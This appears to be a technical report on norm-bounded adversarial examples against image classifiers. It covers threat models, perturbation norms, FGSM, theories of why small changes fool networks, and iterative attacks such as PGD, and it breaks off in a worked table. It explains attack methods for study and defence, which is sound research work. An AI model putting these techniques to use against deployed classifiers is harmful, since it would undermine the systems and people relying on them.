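# Adversarial examples under norm-bounded perturbations: attacks, defences and the limits of the test

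## What a norm-bounded adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered or built to make a machine-learning model err. In the best-known cases, someone takes a photograph that an image classifier labels correctly and changes its pixel values by amounts too small to notice, and the classifier then mislabels it. Researchers have studied the effect heavily since 2013, both as a security problem and as a puzzle about what image classifiers learn. Most of that work requires the size of the change, measured by a mathematical norm, to stay under a fixed limit.

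Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, defines an adversarial example broadly, as any input designed to cause a mistake, even if it is not a small change to an existing input and even if the model gets it right. His preference carries some weight because he coined the phrase. In most of the literature on image classifiers, though, an adversarial example is a slightly changed copy of an image that the model had classified correctly.

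### Classifier, loss and gradient

An image classifier is a function from pixel values to class scores. A greyscale image of h by w pixels is a vector x of hw numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A colour image has three numbers per pixel, so its vector has 3hw. Image files usually store each number as one of 256 levels, which is why fractions such as 8/255 are common in this field. The network first turns x into one raw score per class (the logits). The softmax function then rescales the logits into numbers that sum to 1 and serve as class probabilities. In the notation of *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), F(x) is the vector of these probabilities and C(x) is the predicted label, which is the class with the highest probability.

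Three collections of labelled images recur in this report. MNIST consists of greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 values. CIFAR-10, described in Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 10,000 of them for testing. ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly a network with weights θ does on image x with correct label y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to y, which is about 0.01 if that probability is 99% and about 4.6 if it is 1%. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to θ and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to x. For a CIFAR-10 image, this gradient is a list of 3,072 numbers, one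 per pixel value, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. Computing it takes little computation and uses backpropagation, the same algorithm that computes the gradient for training.

### The discovery in 2013

Two groups found adversarial examples at roughly the same time. One worked on spam and malware, where attackers had been evading classifiers for years. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) considers a classifier that computes a score g(x), positive for malicious inputs and negative for legitimate ones. The attack moves x in small steps down the gradient of g, and whenever x goes beyond a set distance from the original, projects it back to that distance. On MNIST, the attack made a linear classifier label a "3" as a "7", with the total change in grey level capped at 5,000, or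 2.5% of the maximum possible change across all 784 pixels. The altered digit only weakly resembled a 7.

They then attacked malicious-PDF detectors that use keyword counts. An attacker can easily add keywords to a PDF but can hardly remove any without corrupting the file, so they allowed only additions. Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear classifier. The attack worked nearly as well when the attacker could not inspect the detector and instead trained a substitute on 100 files.

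The other group found the effect in deep networks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r that would give an image x a chosen wrong label l:

minimise ‖r‖_2 subject to C(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1.

Here ‖r‖_2 is the Euclidean length of the change. This problem is hard to solve exactly when the classifier is a neural network, so they instead minimised c times the size of r plus the loss of x + r with respect to the label l. They used box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that estimates curvature from successive gradients. The box constraint keeps all pixel values in the legal range. They repeated the search with different values of c to find a small change that still produced the label l.

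"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reported adversarial examples for every network and every image tested. AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet classifier, labelled images of various objects "ostrich" after changes with an average distortion of 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise was much less effective. On MNIST, adversarial changes with a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable but still left 51% of them correctly classified.

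An adversarial image built against one network often fools others, an effect called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000 and trained two networks of different shapes on one half and a third network on the other. Adversarial images made for the first network caused error rates of 26.2% in the second but only 5.9% in the third, compared with about 2.5% for random noise of the same size. When the researchers enlarged the changes to a size of 0.1, the error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while the rate for noise of that size stayed under 3%. Transfer is therefore partial and depends a good deal on how large a change the attacker may make, but it shows that adversarial examples are not merely accidents of one training run.

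### Measuring the size of a change

Comparing attacks requires a number for how much an image has changed. Write δ for the change, so that the altered image is x + δ. Its p-norm is

‖δ‖_p = (|δ_1|^p + |δ_2|^p + … + |δ_n|^p)^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is the sum of the absolute changes, and with p = 2 it is the Euclidean length. As p grows the largest entry dominates, and the l_infinity norm is just the largest absolute change to any value. The l_0 norm counts the values that changed. (It is not strictly a norm, since doubling δ leaves the count as it was, and conventions differ: Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once even if all three of its values change.)

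The perturbation budget ε is the largest norm the change may have, and the norm ball around x is the set of all inputs within ε of x. In l_infinity the ball is a box, in which each value can independently move up or down by at most ε.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for defended models, uses the customary budgets of 8/255 in l_infinity or 0.5 in l_2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in l_infinity for ImageNet. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so if every value moves by the full 8/255, the Euclidean (l_2) length of the change is √3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74. The table gives the sizes of a few changes in all four norms, counting each colour value separately.

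| Change to a CIFAR-10 image | l_0 | l_1 | l_2 | l_infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 3,072 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| One pixel goes from black to white | 3 | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |
| l_2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly over all values | 3,072 | 27.7 | 0.5 | 0.009 |
| l_2 budget of 0.5, spent on a single value | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A faint shift across the whole picture and a single white speck are almost exactly the same size in l_2. Neither of the two usual CIFAR-10 budgets contains the other. The top row is more than three times the l_2 limit, and the bottom row is about sixteen times the l_infinity limit. A robustness figure therefore means little without its norm and budget.

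### Why researchers settled on norm balls

Testing a classifier on new images requires knowing their correct labels. For arbitrary images, people have to supply those labels, which is slow and expensive, and an attack produces new images for every model tested. A small enough norm ball removes the need for human labelling. If no change allowed within the ball around a cat picture can turn the cat into a dog, then every point in the ball has the label "cat", and a computer can score the attack. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described this as copying labels from nearby points. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call it label propagation.

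Goodfellow and colleagues also argued for l_infinity in particular. An 8-bit image discards all detail finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not respond to changes below that threshold, however many pixels they affect. This argument does not justify the budgets now in use, such as 8/255, which is eight times the threshold. Those budgets rest on the simpler judgement that the change preserves the true class. The same judgement allows a much larger budget on MNIST, commonly 0.3, because the digits are nearly pure black and white and people read them easily through grey noise.

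Goodfellow later stressed that the budget should be as large as it can be without changing the class, so that the test covers as much of the space of possible images as possible, and that invisibility was never the aim. Some norms suit this purpose better than others. Goodfellow compared a noisy "4", with random changes of up to 0.3 on every pixel, with pairs of different digits from MNIST. In l_2, the noisy 4 was 4.8 from the clean one, but a 4 and a 9 in the dataset were only 2.83 apart, so a ball large enough to include the noise could also include a different digit. In l_infinity, the noise was smaller than the distance between the closest pair of different digits, at 0.3 against 0.76. Goodfellow granted that l_0 and l_1 can do better in other examples, and meant the comparison mainly as a warning against l_2.

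The norm-bounded setting was meant for basic research. Goodfellow calls it a toy game, and had hoped that a solution to it would also work on inputs that can't be labelled automatically. The researchers who used it knew that norms are a crude measure of visual similarity.

### What the attacker wants and knows

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat it as part of the defence, because without one nobody can say what would count as breaking the defence. The norm ball defines what the attacker may do, but not the attacker's goal or knowledge.

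An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong label the attacker chose. A thief trying to get through a door with face recognition needs a targeted attack, because the model has to mistake the thief for someone who is allowed in. Targeted attacks are harder, and how much harder depends on the target, so Carlini and Wagner report results for a random wrong class, the easiest class to target and the hardest.

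In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs or has no access to it at all. Papers use "black-box" loosely. Some allow unlimited queries, and some reveal the class probabilities while others reveal only the label. Attacks with no access rely on transfer, in which the attacker builds adversarial examples against a substitute model and sends them to the real one. Goodfellow reproduces an experiment in which Liu and colleagues built images to fool four ImageNet networks at once and then tried them on a fifth. The fifth network's accuracy fell to between 0 and 6%, though with changes of about 17 levels out of 255, over four times the ImageNet budget given above.

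Most defence research assumes a white-box attacker who acts after the defender has fixed the model. Carlini and colleagues justify this with the cryptographic principle that a defender should not count on keeping the method secret. A model that withstands every white-box attack within the budget also withstands every black-box one, but the converse does not hold.

### Robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. For robust accuracy, an image counts only if the model gets it right everywhere in the norm ball around it:

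robust accuracy = average over test pairs (x, y) of [1 if C(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε, otherwise 0].

Suppose a model classifies 9,200 of 10,000 test images correctly, and 4,200 of those have an adversarial example within the budget. Its clean accuracy is 92% and its robust accuracy is 50%. Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, because the budget always allows leaving the image unchanged. It considers the worst case around each image but averages over images, so it guarantees nothing about any particular input. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) use the loss instead of counting correct classifications. Their measure is the expected value of the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over the allowed changes δ. An attacker looks for the δ that maximises the loss, and a defender chooses the model parameters θ to minimise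 the expected maximum.

Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for networks of useful size. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that no known method solves it efficiently in general. In practice, researchers run an attack and report the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly. An image counts as correctly classified when the attack fails, although an adversarial example may exist that the attack missed. The published figures are therefore upper bounds on robust accuracy, and how close they are to the true value depends on the attack. Trying random points in the ball is not an adequate attack, as the MNIST noise experiment showed, so most attacks follow the gradient.

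## The fast gradient sign method and why small changes fool networks

Szegedy and colleagues ran an iterative optimisation for every adversarial image. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs only one gradient computation per image. They derived it from the theory that adversarial examples exist because neural networks behave too much like linear functions. The attack is still used, but some measurements conflict with the theory, and researchers have proposed several alternatives.

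### Deriving the attack

For a neural network there is no formula for the change δ within the budget that makes the loss L(θ, x + δ, y) largest. For small changes, though, the loss stays close to its tangent plane at x. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Then

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g·δ,

where g·δ = g_1δ_1 + … + g_nδ_n. The first term is fixed, so the attacker has to maximise g·δ subject to ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε. Hölder's inequality caps g·δ at ε‖g‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, and some δ always reaches the cap. The q-norm is the dual norm of the p-norm. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, derives the attack this way for all p at once.

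In l_infinity each δ_i can take any value from −ε to ε, whatever the others do. The best choice is ε with the sign of g_i, which adds ε|g_i| to the loss, and the total gain is ε‖g‖_1. This is FGSM:

x′ = x + ε sign(∇_x L(θ, x, y)).

In l_2 the best change points along the gradient and has length ε, so δ = εg/‖g‖_2 and the gain is ε‖g‖_2. In l_1 each unit of change to value i gains |g_i|, so the attacker changes only the value with the largest |g_i| and gains ε‖g‖_∞. The table gives the results for an image of three values, with g = (3, −2, 1) and ε = 0.1.

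| Norm of the budget | Best change δ | Gain in the linearised loss |
|---|---|---|
| l_infinity | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 × (3 + 2 + 1) = 0.6 |
| l_2 | (0.080, −0.053, 0.027) | 0.1 × √14 ≈ 0.37 |
| l_1 | (0.1, 0, 0) | 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 |

FGSM keeps only the signs of the gradient, so a pixel that hardly affects the loss moves as far as one that affects it a great deal. In l_infinity this costs the attacker nothing, because moving one pixel uses up none of the budget for the others. (Pixel values have to stay between 0 and 1, so in practice a large l_1 budget spills over from the largest gradient entry to the next ones.)

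### A linear model with 3,072 weights

Take a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 images that computes a score w·x + b and answers "cat" when the score is positive. Suppose that each of its 3,072 weights is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 moves every value by 8/255 against the sign of its weight, and the score falls by

3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

If random noise instead moves each value up or down by 8/255 with equal chance, the contributions mostly cancel. The average change in the score is zero, and the typical (root-mean-square) change is √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017. The attack moves the score √3,072 ≈ 55 times as far. To match it, the noise would need an amplitude of about 1.7, but the values only range from 0 to 1.

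Whether lowering the score by 0.96 changes the label depends on the image's original score. In a logistic model, a score of 0.5 means a 62% probability of "cat". The attack reduces that probability to 39%, which changes the label, while typical noise moves it by less than half a percentage point. An image with a score of 5 keeps its label under both the attack and the noise.

Goodfellow and colleagues point out that an attack on n values with weights of average size m moves the score by εmn, while its l_infinity size stays at ε however large n is. The attack's advantage over noise grows as √n, and is about 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet networks. This can happen even in a simple, well-trained model.

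For logistic regression FGSM finds the true worst case, because the loss depends on the image only through the score, and the score is exactly linear. Let the label y be 1 or −1, and write softplus(z) for log(1 + e^z). The loss is softplus(−y(w·x + b)). The attacker wants y(w·x + b) as low as possible, and the change δ = −εy sign(w) lowers it by ε‖w‖_1. The worst-case loss is therefore

softplus(ε‖w‖_1 − y(w·x + b)).

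Goodfellow and colleagues instead give softplus(y(ε‖w‖_1 − w·x − b)), which wrongly multiplies the ε‖w‖_1 term by the label y. They took the sign of the gradient to be −sign(w), which is true only when y = 1. When y = −1, their expression describes a perturbation that lowers the classifier's loss.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports the exact attack on a logistic model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. At ε = 0.25, the attack raised the error rate to 99%. The perturbation was the pattern of signs of the model's weights, and it looked nothing like a 3 or a 7.

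The formula resembles L1 weight decay, a standard technique that adds a multiple of ‖w‖_1 to the training loss to keep the weights small, but here the penalty is inside the softplus. Once the model classifies an image with a margin well above ε‖w‖_1, the penalty on that image fades, whereas weight decay continues to penalise the weights. The difference was large in deep networks. Training on FGSM examples with ε = 0.25 worked well on MNIST, but an L1 coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer left the network stuck at over 5% error on its training set.

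### FGSM against neural networks

Goodfellow and colleagues then applied the formula to networks, where it is only an approximation. Most of their tests used maxout networks, whose hidden units each output the largest of several linear functions. The table gives error rates on FGSM examples and, where the paper reports it, the model's average confidence in its wrong answers.

| Model | Data | ε | Error | Confidence when wrong |
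|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier without hidden layers | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Twelve maxout networks averaged | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | – |
| Generative model (MP-DBM) | MNIST | 0.25 | 97.5% | – |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The CIFAR-10 budget is not comparable with the usual 8/255, because it applied to preprocessed images whose values had a standard deviation of about 0.5. On ImageNet, changing each value by 0.007 was enough to alter the label the GoogLeNet network gave an image.

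Two rows of the table report tests of other explanations. If adversarial examples came from quirks of individual networks, averaging twelve networks should have cancelled the quirks out, but it barely helped. Some had thought the MP-DBM would be protected because it models the images themselves as well as their labels, but it was fooled too.

FGSM required little enough computation to use during training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on an equal mix of the ordinary loss and the loss on FGSM examples, which they regenerated using the current weights. The network's error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although its average confidence on misclassified examples was still 81.4%. Error on clean digits also fell slightly, to 0.78%. Training with random noise of the same size had almost no effect: the error on FGSM examples was 86.2% when each pixel moved by exactly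 ε up or down, and 90.4% with uniform noise. This matches the linear calculation, since random noise rarely points in a harmful direction. The 17.9% figure is for the attack used in training, and networks trained this way later failed against attacks that take several steps.

### Whether networks are linear enough

The success of FGSM was Goodfellow and colleagues' main evidence for the linear explanation. They reasoned that if a method that assumes linearity works this well, networks must be fairly linear. They had reason to expect this, because networks built from nearly linear parts are easier to train, and designers therefore choose units such as the ReLU, which outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise.

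They also moved an image of a 4 along the FGSM direction and recorded the logits. The logits changed almost linearly over long stretches, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε. Adversarial examples therefore fill broad regions rather than tiny pockets. This would help explain transfer, because any change roughly along the gradient can fool a network, and networks trained for the same task presumably learn similar weights.

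To check this, they gave adversarial examples made for a maxout network to the linear softmax classifier and to a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored point. Among examples that the maxout network and the other model both got wrong, the softmax classifier chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network 54.3% of the time. Linear behaviour thus seems to explain a good part of transfer but not all of it, since even a model as different as the RBF network agreed 54.3% of the time. The RBF network also had an average confidence of only 1.2% in its mistakes on FGSM examples. But it generalises poorly, and the researchers could not train deeper versions that resisted attack without high error on the training set.

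Five years later, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) directly measured how linear networks are between an image and its FGSM version. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of a huge number of small regions, and the paper gave an algorithm that finds every point where a straight line through the space of images crosses from one region into the next. The lines from test images to their FGSM versions had many linear pieces, whereas a network that was linear between the two images would have produced only one. On MNIST, for the median image, the FGSM direction had 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of length as a random direction. For a quarter of the images the ratio was 0.99 or lower, so the FGSM direction does not always have more pieces.

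A function with many small bends could still be nearly linear, so Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the path to the perturbed image. They found an average error of more than 250% and concluded that the assumption behind the linear explanation was false.

I would not go quite so far, a reader of Goodfellow and colleagues might answer, and with some justice.

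The 250% figure compares whole gradients, and a gradient can change in thousands of components while the loss keeps rising along the one line that the attacker follows. The measurement does show that an image and its adversarial version don't share a tangent plane. Networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer pieces along the same lines, so they were more linear than the vulnerable ones. This fits poorly with describing vulnerable networks as "too linear". A linear function can be robust if its slope is small, so the size of the slope probably matters more than whether it is constant.

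Near-linearity has more support in theory, at least for networks with random weights. In *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, Montanari and Wu (2022) prove that for an input of d values with Euclidean length √d, one step along the gradient flips the sign of the network's output with probability approaching 1 as d grows, while the step becomes vanishingly short relative to the input. The linear case shows why. An output b·x, where b is a weight vector, has a typical size of about ‖b‖_2 at such an input. Moving a distance of 1 along b changes the output by ‖b‖_2, so a step of roughly constant length is enough to flip the sign. For d = 3,072, a step of length 1 is about 2% of the input's length.

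It is hard to prove that a network is close enough to linear. Earlier proofs showed that the network was nearly linear throughout a neighbourhood of the input, and they needed limits on its width. Montanari and Wu needed near-linearity only along the gradient, and their result holds for any width. Two later papers, *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), extend this kind of theory to convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image.

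An older argument uses only geometry. If the inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere and each class covers a sizeable share of it, almost every input lies close to a boundary between classes. Montanari and Wu note that this explains why adversarial examples are everywhere, but not why a single gradient step finds them. Their own theorem assumes random weights, so it describes networks before training. The one result they cite for trained networks covers training sets of at most √d examples, where d is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10, that would be 55 of the 50,000 training images.

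### Features that predict well but change easily

In the linear explanation, adversarial directions are a by-product of how networks compute. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that many of these directions correspond to real patterns in images that predict the label well but that people can't see. On their account, networks learn to use these patterns because training rewards only accuracy, and an attacker can reverse the patterns with a small change to the image.

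Their definitions are for two classes, with the label y equal to 1 or −1. A feature is any function f from images to numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if it correlates with the label, so that the average of y·f(x) is at least some ρ > 0. It is robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after an attacker changes each image, so that the average of the minimum of y·f(x + δ) over the allowed changes δ is at least some γ > 0. A feature that is useful but not robustly useful is called a useful, non-robust feature.

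In an example adapted from Zhao, one feature equals the label y, which is +1 or −1, 90% of the time. Another 3,072 weak features are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0.05y and standard deviation 1. Each weak feature's sign predicts the label 52% of the time. Their average has the same mean but a standard deviation of only 1/√3,072 ≈ 0.018, so its sign is right 99.7% of the time. If an attacker shifts every feature by 0.1 against the label, a tenth of a weak feature's standard deviation, the average's accuracy falls to 0.3%, while the strong feature still gives 90%. Training only for clean accuracy will favour the weak features, so making a model robust can reduce its clean accuracy.

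The arithmetic is the same as in the linear model above, where many tiny shifts add up. The two accounts are compatible, as Montanari and Wu remark. Ilyas and colleagues add a claim about the data, which they tested with an unusual experiment.

They took each CIFAR-10 training image, chose another class as a target, and computed a small change to the image that made a standard network predict the target. They then labelled the changed image as the target class. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled. An image labelled "cat", for example, might show a dog and no visible trace of a cat. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on the ordinary, correctly labelled test set. If the changes had exploited only quirks of the first network, the new one should have learned nothing useful.

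| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Chance accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10%. The last row is more telling because all images of a class get the same wrong label. A network that relied on the visible objects would repeat those wrong labels on the test set, for instance by mislabelling dogs the same way, and would score below chance. The network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned a good deal from the tiny changes.

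Ilyas and colleagues also ran a converse experiment, using a network that adversarial training had made robust. For each training image, they adjusted an unrelated image until the robust network's last hidden layer responded to it as it did to the training image. The new images kept mainly the features that the robust network used. Ordinary training on them gave a classifier with good accuracy on both clean and attacked test images, so ordinary training does not produce fragile networks on every dataset. When they repeated the procedure with a standard network in place of the robust one, the classifier had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness.

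If this account is right, adversarial examples should transfer between networks, because networks trained on similar data should learn the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the mislabelled images, with each image's target label determined by its original class. Adversarial examples from the original network most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these images.

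### The replies of 2019

The online journal Distill published a set of comments on the paper in August 2019. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether the altered images contained faint traces of ordinary, robust features. He trained a linear model on ten features that he could prove robust. With random targets it reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set, so some of the accuracy in that experiment comes from robust features. (Goh compares this with a total accuracy of 88%, but the table by Ilyas and colleagues gives 63.3% for CIFAR-10 and 87.9% for the reduced ImageNet.) With targets fixed by class the linear model reached 6.81%, below chance, and Goh accepted that fragile features probably explain most of the original accuracy in that version of the experiment.

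A feature can meet the definition by combining a useful, robust part with a useless, fragile one, a weakness Goh (2019) discussed in a second comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) conceded the point but answered that such features could not have produced the 43.7%. They argued that the attack would have flipped only the useless part, so the new network would have learned to associate the robust part with the wrong class.

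In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a model on unaltered images that were all mislabelled, and it also generalised to the original test set. He regards the adversarial version of this experiment as a special case of learning from another model's errors. Engstrom and colleagues see the same process in both. If a mediocre model labels a horse on grass "frog" because it associates green with frogs, a model trained on that label can learn the real association between green and frogs.

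Nakkiran (2019) raised the most substantial objection in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, where he built adversarial examples that contain no useful features. His attack pushes an image towards a wrong class for one network while keeping ten other networks correct. With perturbations limited to 8/255, it fooled the intended network 98.6% of the time, but only 0.8% of the examples fooled a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack. When he repeated the mislabelling experiment with these examples, the network trained on them scored 2.5% on the ordinary test set, compared with 23.7% for one trained on standard adversarial examples.

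He also constructed a problem without fragile features. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With black as −1 and white as 1, a simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A network trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01 per pixel. The same network had been robust after one pass through the data, so the fragility came from memorising wrong labels.

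Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had meant only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, not all, so fixing "bugs" in models will not remove the problem. They added that Nakkiran's examples do not transfer to other models and are not useful as training data, which fits the link they had drawn between the two properties. Their reply seems right, and the features account remains a good explanation of the adversarial examples that standard attacks find and of why they transfer. It can't explain the ones in random networks, which have learned no features from data.

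### Work since 2025

Researchers have not settled on one cause for why small changes fool networks. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists candidates from earlier work, which are the geometry of decision boundaries, non-robust features, local linearity, and weight matrices that stretch some directions too much. The paper then investigates another candidate, the directions that a layer's weight matrix shrinks the most.

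The newest of the broader proposals attributes adversarial examples to superposition. A network often represents more features than a layer has dimensions, so their directions can't all be at right angles, and activating one feature partly activates others. On natural images, few features are active at once and this interference stays small. An attacker can combine many small activations so that the interference adds up. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that this may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. In small artificial networks, they found that changing the amount of superposition changes robustness, and that adversarial training changes the amount of superposition. They also found the second effect in ResNet18, a standard image classifier.

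Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) test a narrower claim more closely in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. In their artificial task, each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence, so they can recompute it after any change without assuming that a norm ball preserves it. The network has to compress its input into a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. They calculated the most damaging direction from the weights, and attacks that followed the gradient came very close to it, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for ninety classes in thirty (1 would be a perfect match). When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

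In the same setting, separately trained networks arranged their features differently when the inputs were independent of one another, and 5% of attacks transferred between them. The share rose to 98% when correlations between the inputs forced all the networks into nearly the same arrangement.

The evidence from real images is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10 and measured how well interference in the final layer predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes. The correlation was 0.89 when that layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, but 0.16 when it had ten. Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, so interference in the final layer explains little about those attacks. Interference in earlier layers may explain more. Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for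 adversarial examples.

Another line of theory concerns how large a network must be to fit its data smoothly, so that a small change to the input can cause only a small change in the output. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main result, which Bubeck and Sellke call a law of robustness. For certain well-behaved distributions of data, fitting n examples of d values smoothly takes on the order of n × d parameters, far more than fitting them without requiring smoothness. For the CIFAR-10 training set, that is about 154 million parameters. The law is consistent with Nakkiran's black and white squares, where the network's output had to change sharply to fit wrong labels. A much weaker version holds for arbitrary data: the steepest slope of a network that fits the data must grow at least in proportion to n^(1/d). With d = 3,072, going from one training image to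 50,000 raises that bound by less than half of one per cent.

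## Iterative attacks and projected gradient descent

FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original image, and takes one step to the edge of the norm ball. If the gradient changes direction along the way, the model can still classify the resulting image correctly. Iterative attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. They need more computation but find adversarial examples that FGSM misses, so a robustness figure based on FGSM alone is usually too high.

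### The basic iterative method

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced the simplest version, the basic iterative method. It starts at the original image, x_0 = x, and repeats

x_{t+1} = clip(x_t + α sign(∇_x L(θ, x_t, y))).

Each iteration takes an FGSM step of a small size α. If a step moves a pixel value more than ε from its original value or outside the legal pixel range, the clip function returns it to the nearest allowed value. On the 0–255 scale with ε = 8, a value that starts at 250 can end anywhere between 242 and 255.

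Kurakin and colleagues set α to one level and took min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, which is 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. They chose the number of steps by a rule of thumb, so that a value could reach the edge of the ball without the experiments requiring too much computation. They attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, on all 50,000 validation images. FGSM halved the accuracy even at ε = 2, but raising ε as far as 32 hardly reduced it further. The iterative method reduced accuracy more than FGSM did for ε below 48.

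On ImageNet, an untargeted attack can succeed by making the model mistake one breed of sled dog for another. Kurakin and colleagues therefore also ran a version that targets the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability, stepping down the gradient of the loss for that class. This version made the model misclassify most images even at fairly small perturbation budgets. The advantage of many steps over one is largest in targeted attacks. When Carlini and Wagner attacked Inception v3 with randomly chosen target classes, FGSM reached the target for 2% of images and the iterative method for 99%.

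### An example with two values

Take an image with only two values, and let a and b be the changes to them, each between −1 and 1. Suppose the loss is

L = a + b − 3ab,

so the gradient is (1 − 3b, 1 − 3a). At the origin the loss is 0 and the gradient is (1, 1). FGSM therefore moves to (1, 1), where the loss is 1 + 1 − 3 = −1. The attack has lowered the loss it was supposed to raise, because the tangent plane at the origin leaves out the product term, which dominates at that distance.

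The basic iterative method with steps of 0.25 does slightly better. It moves to (0.25, 0.25), where the loss is 0.31 and both gradient components are still positive, and then to (0.5, 0.5), where the loss is 0.25 and both are negative. The next step returns to (0.25, 0.25), and the attack keeps alternating between these two points. Since a and b start equal and the formula is symmetric in them, they stay equal, and no point with a = b has a loss above 1/3. The maximum loss is 3, at (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

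### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, adds a random start:

1. Pick a random point in the norm ball around the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss there and take a step of size α. In l_infinity the step follows the sign of the gradient, and in l_2 it follows the gradient itself, scaled to length α.
3. Project the result, which means replacing it with the nearest point that lies both in the norm ball and in the legal pixel range.
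4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Restart from new random points. The image counts as correctly classified only if every run fails.

The method is called "descent" because optimisers usually minimise, and gradient ascent on the loss is the same as gradient descent on its negative. For the l_infinity norm, the projection is the clip function above. For the l_2 norm, the projection rescales any perturbation longer than ε to length ε and keeps its direction.

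In the two-value example, steps of 0.25 from the random start (0.3, −0.1) reach the maximum in six steps.

| Step | (a, b) | Signs of the gradient | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.30, −0.10) | +, + | 0.29 |
| 1 | (0.55, 0.15) | +, − | 0.45 |
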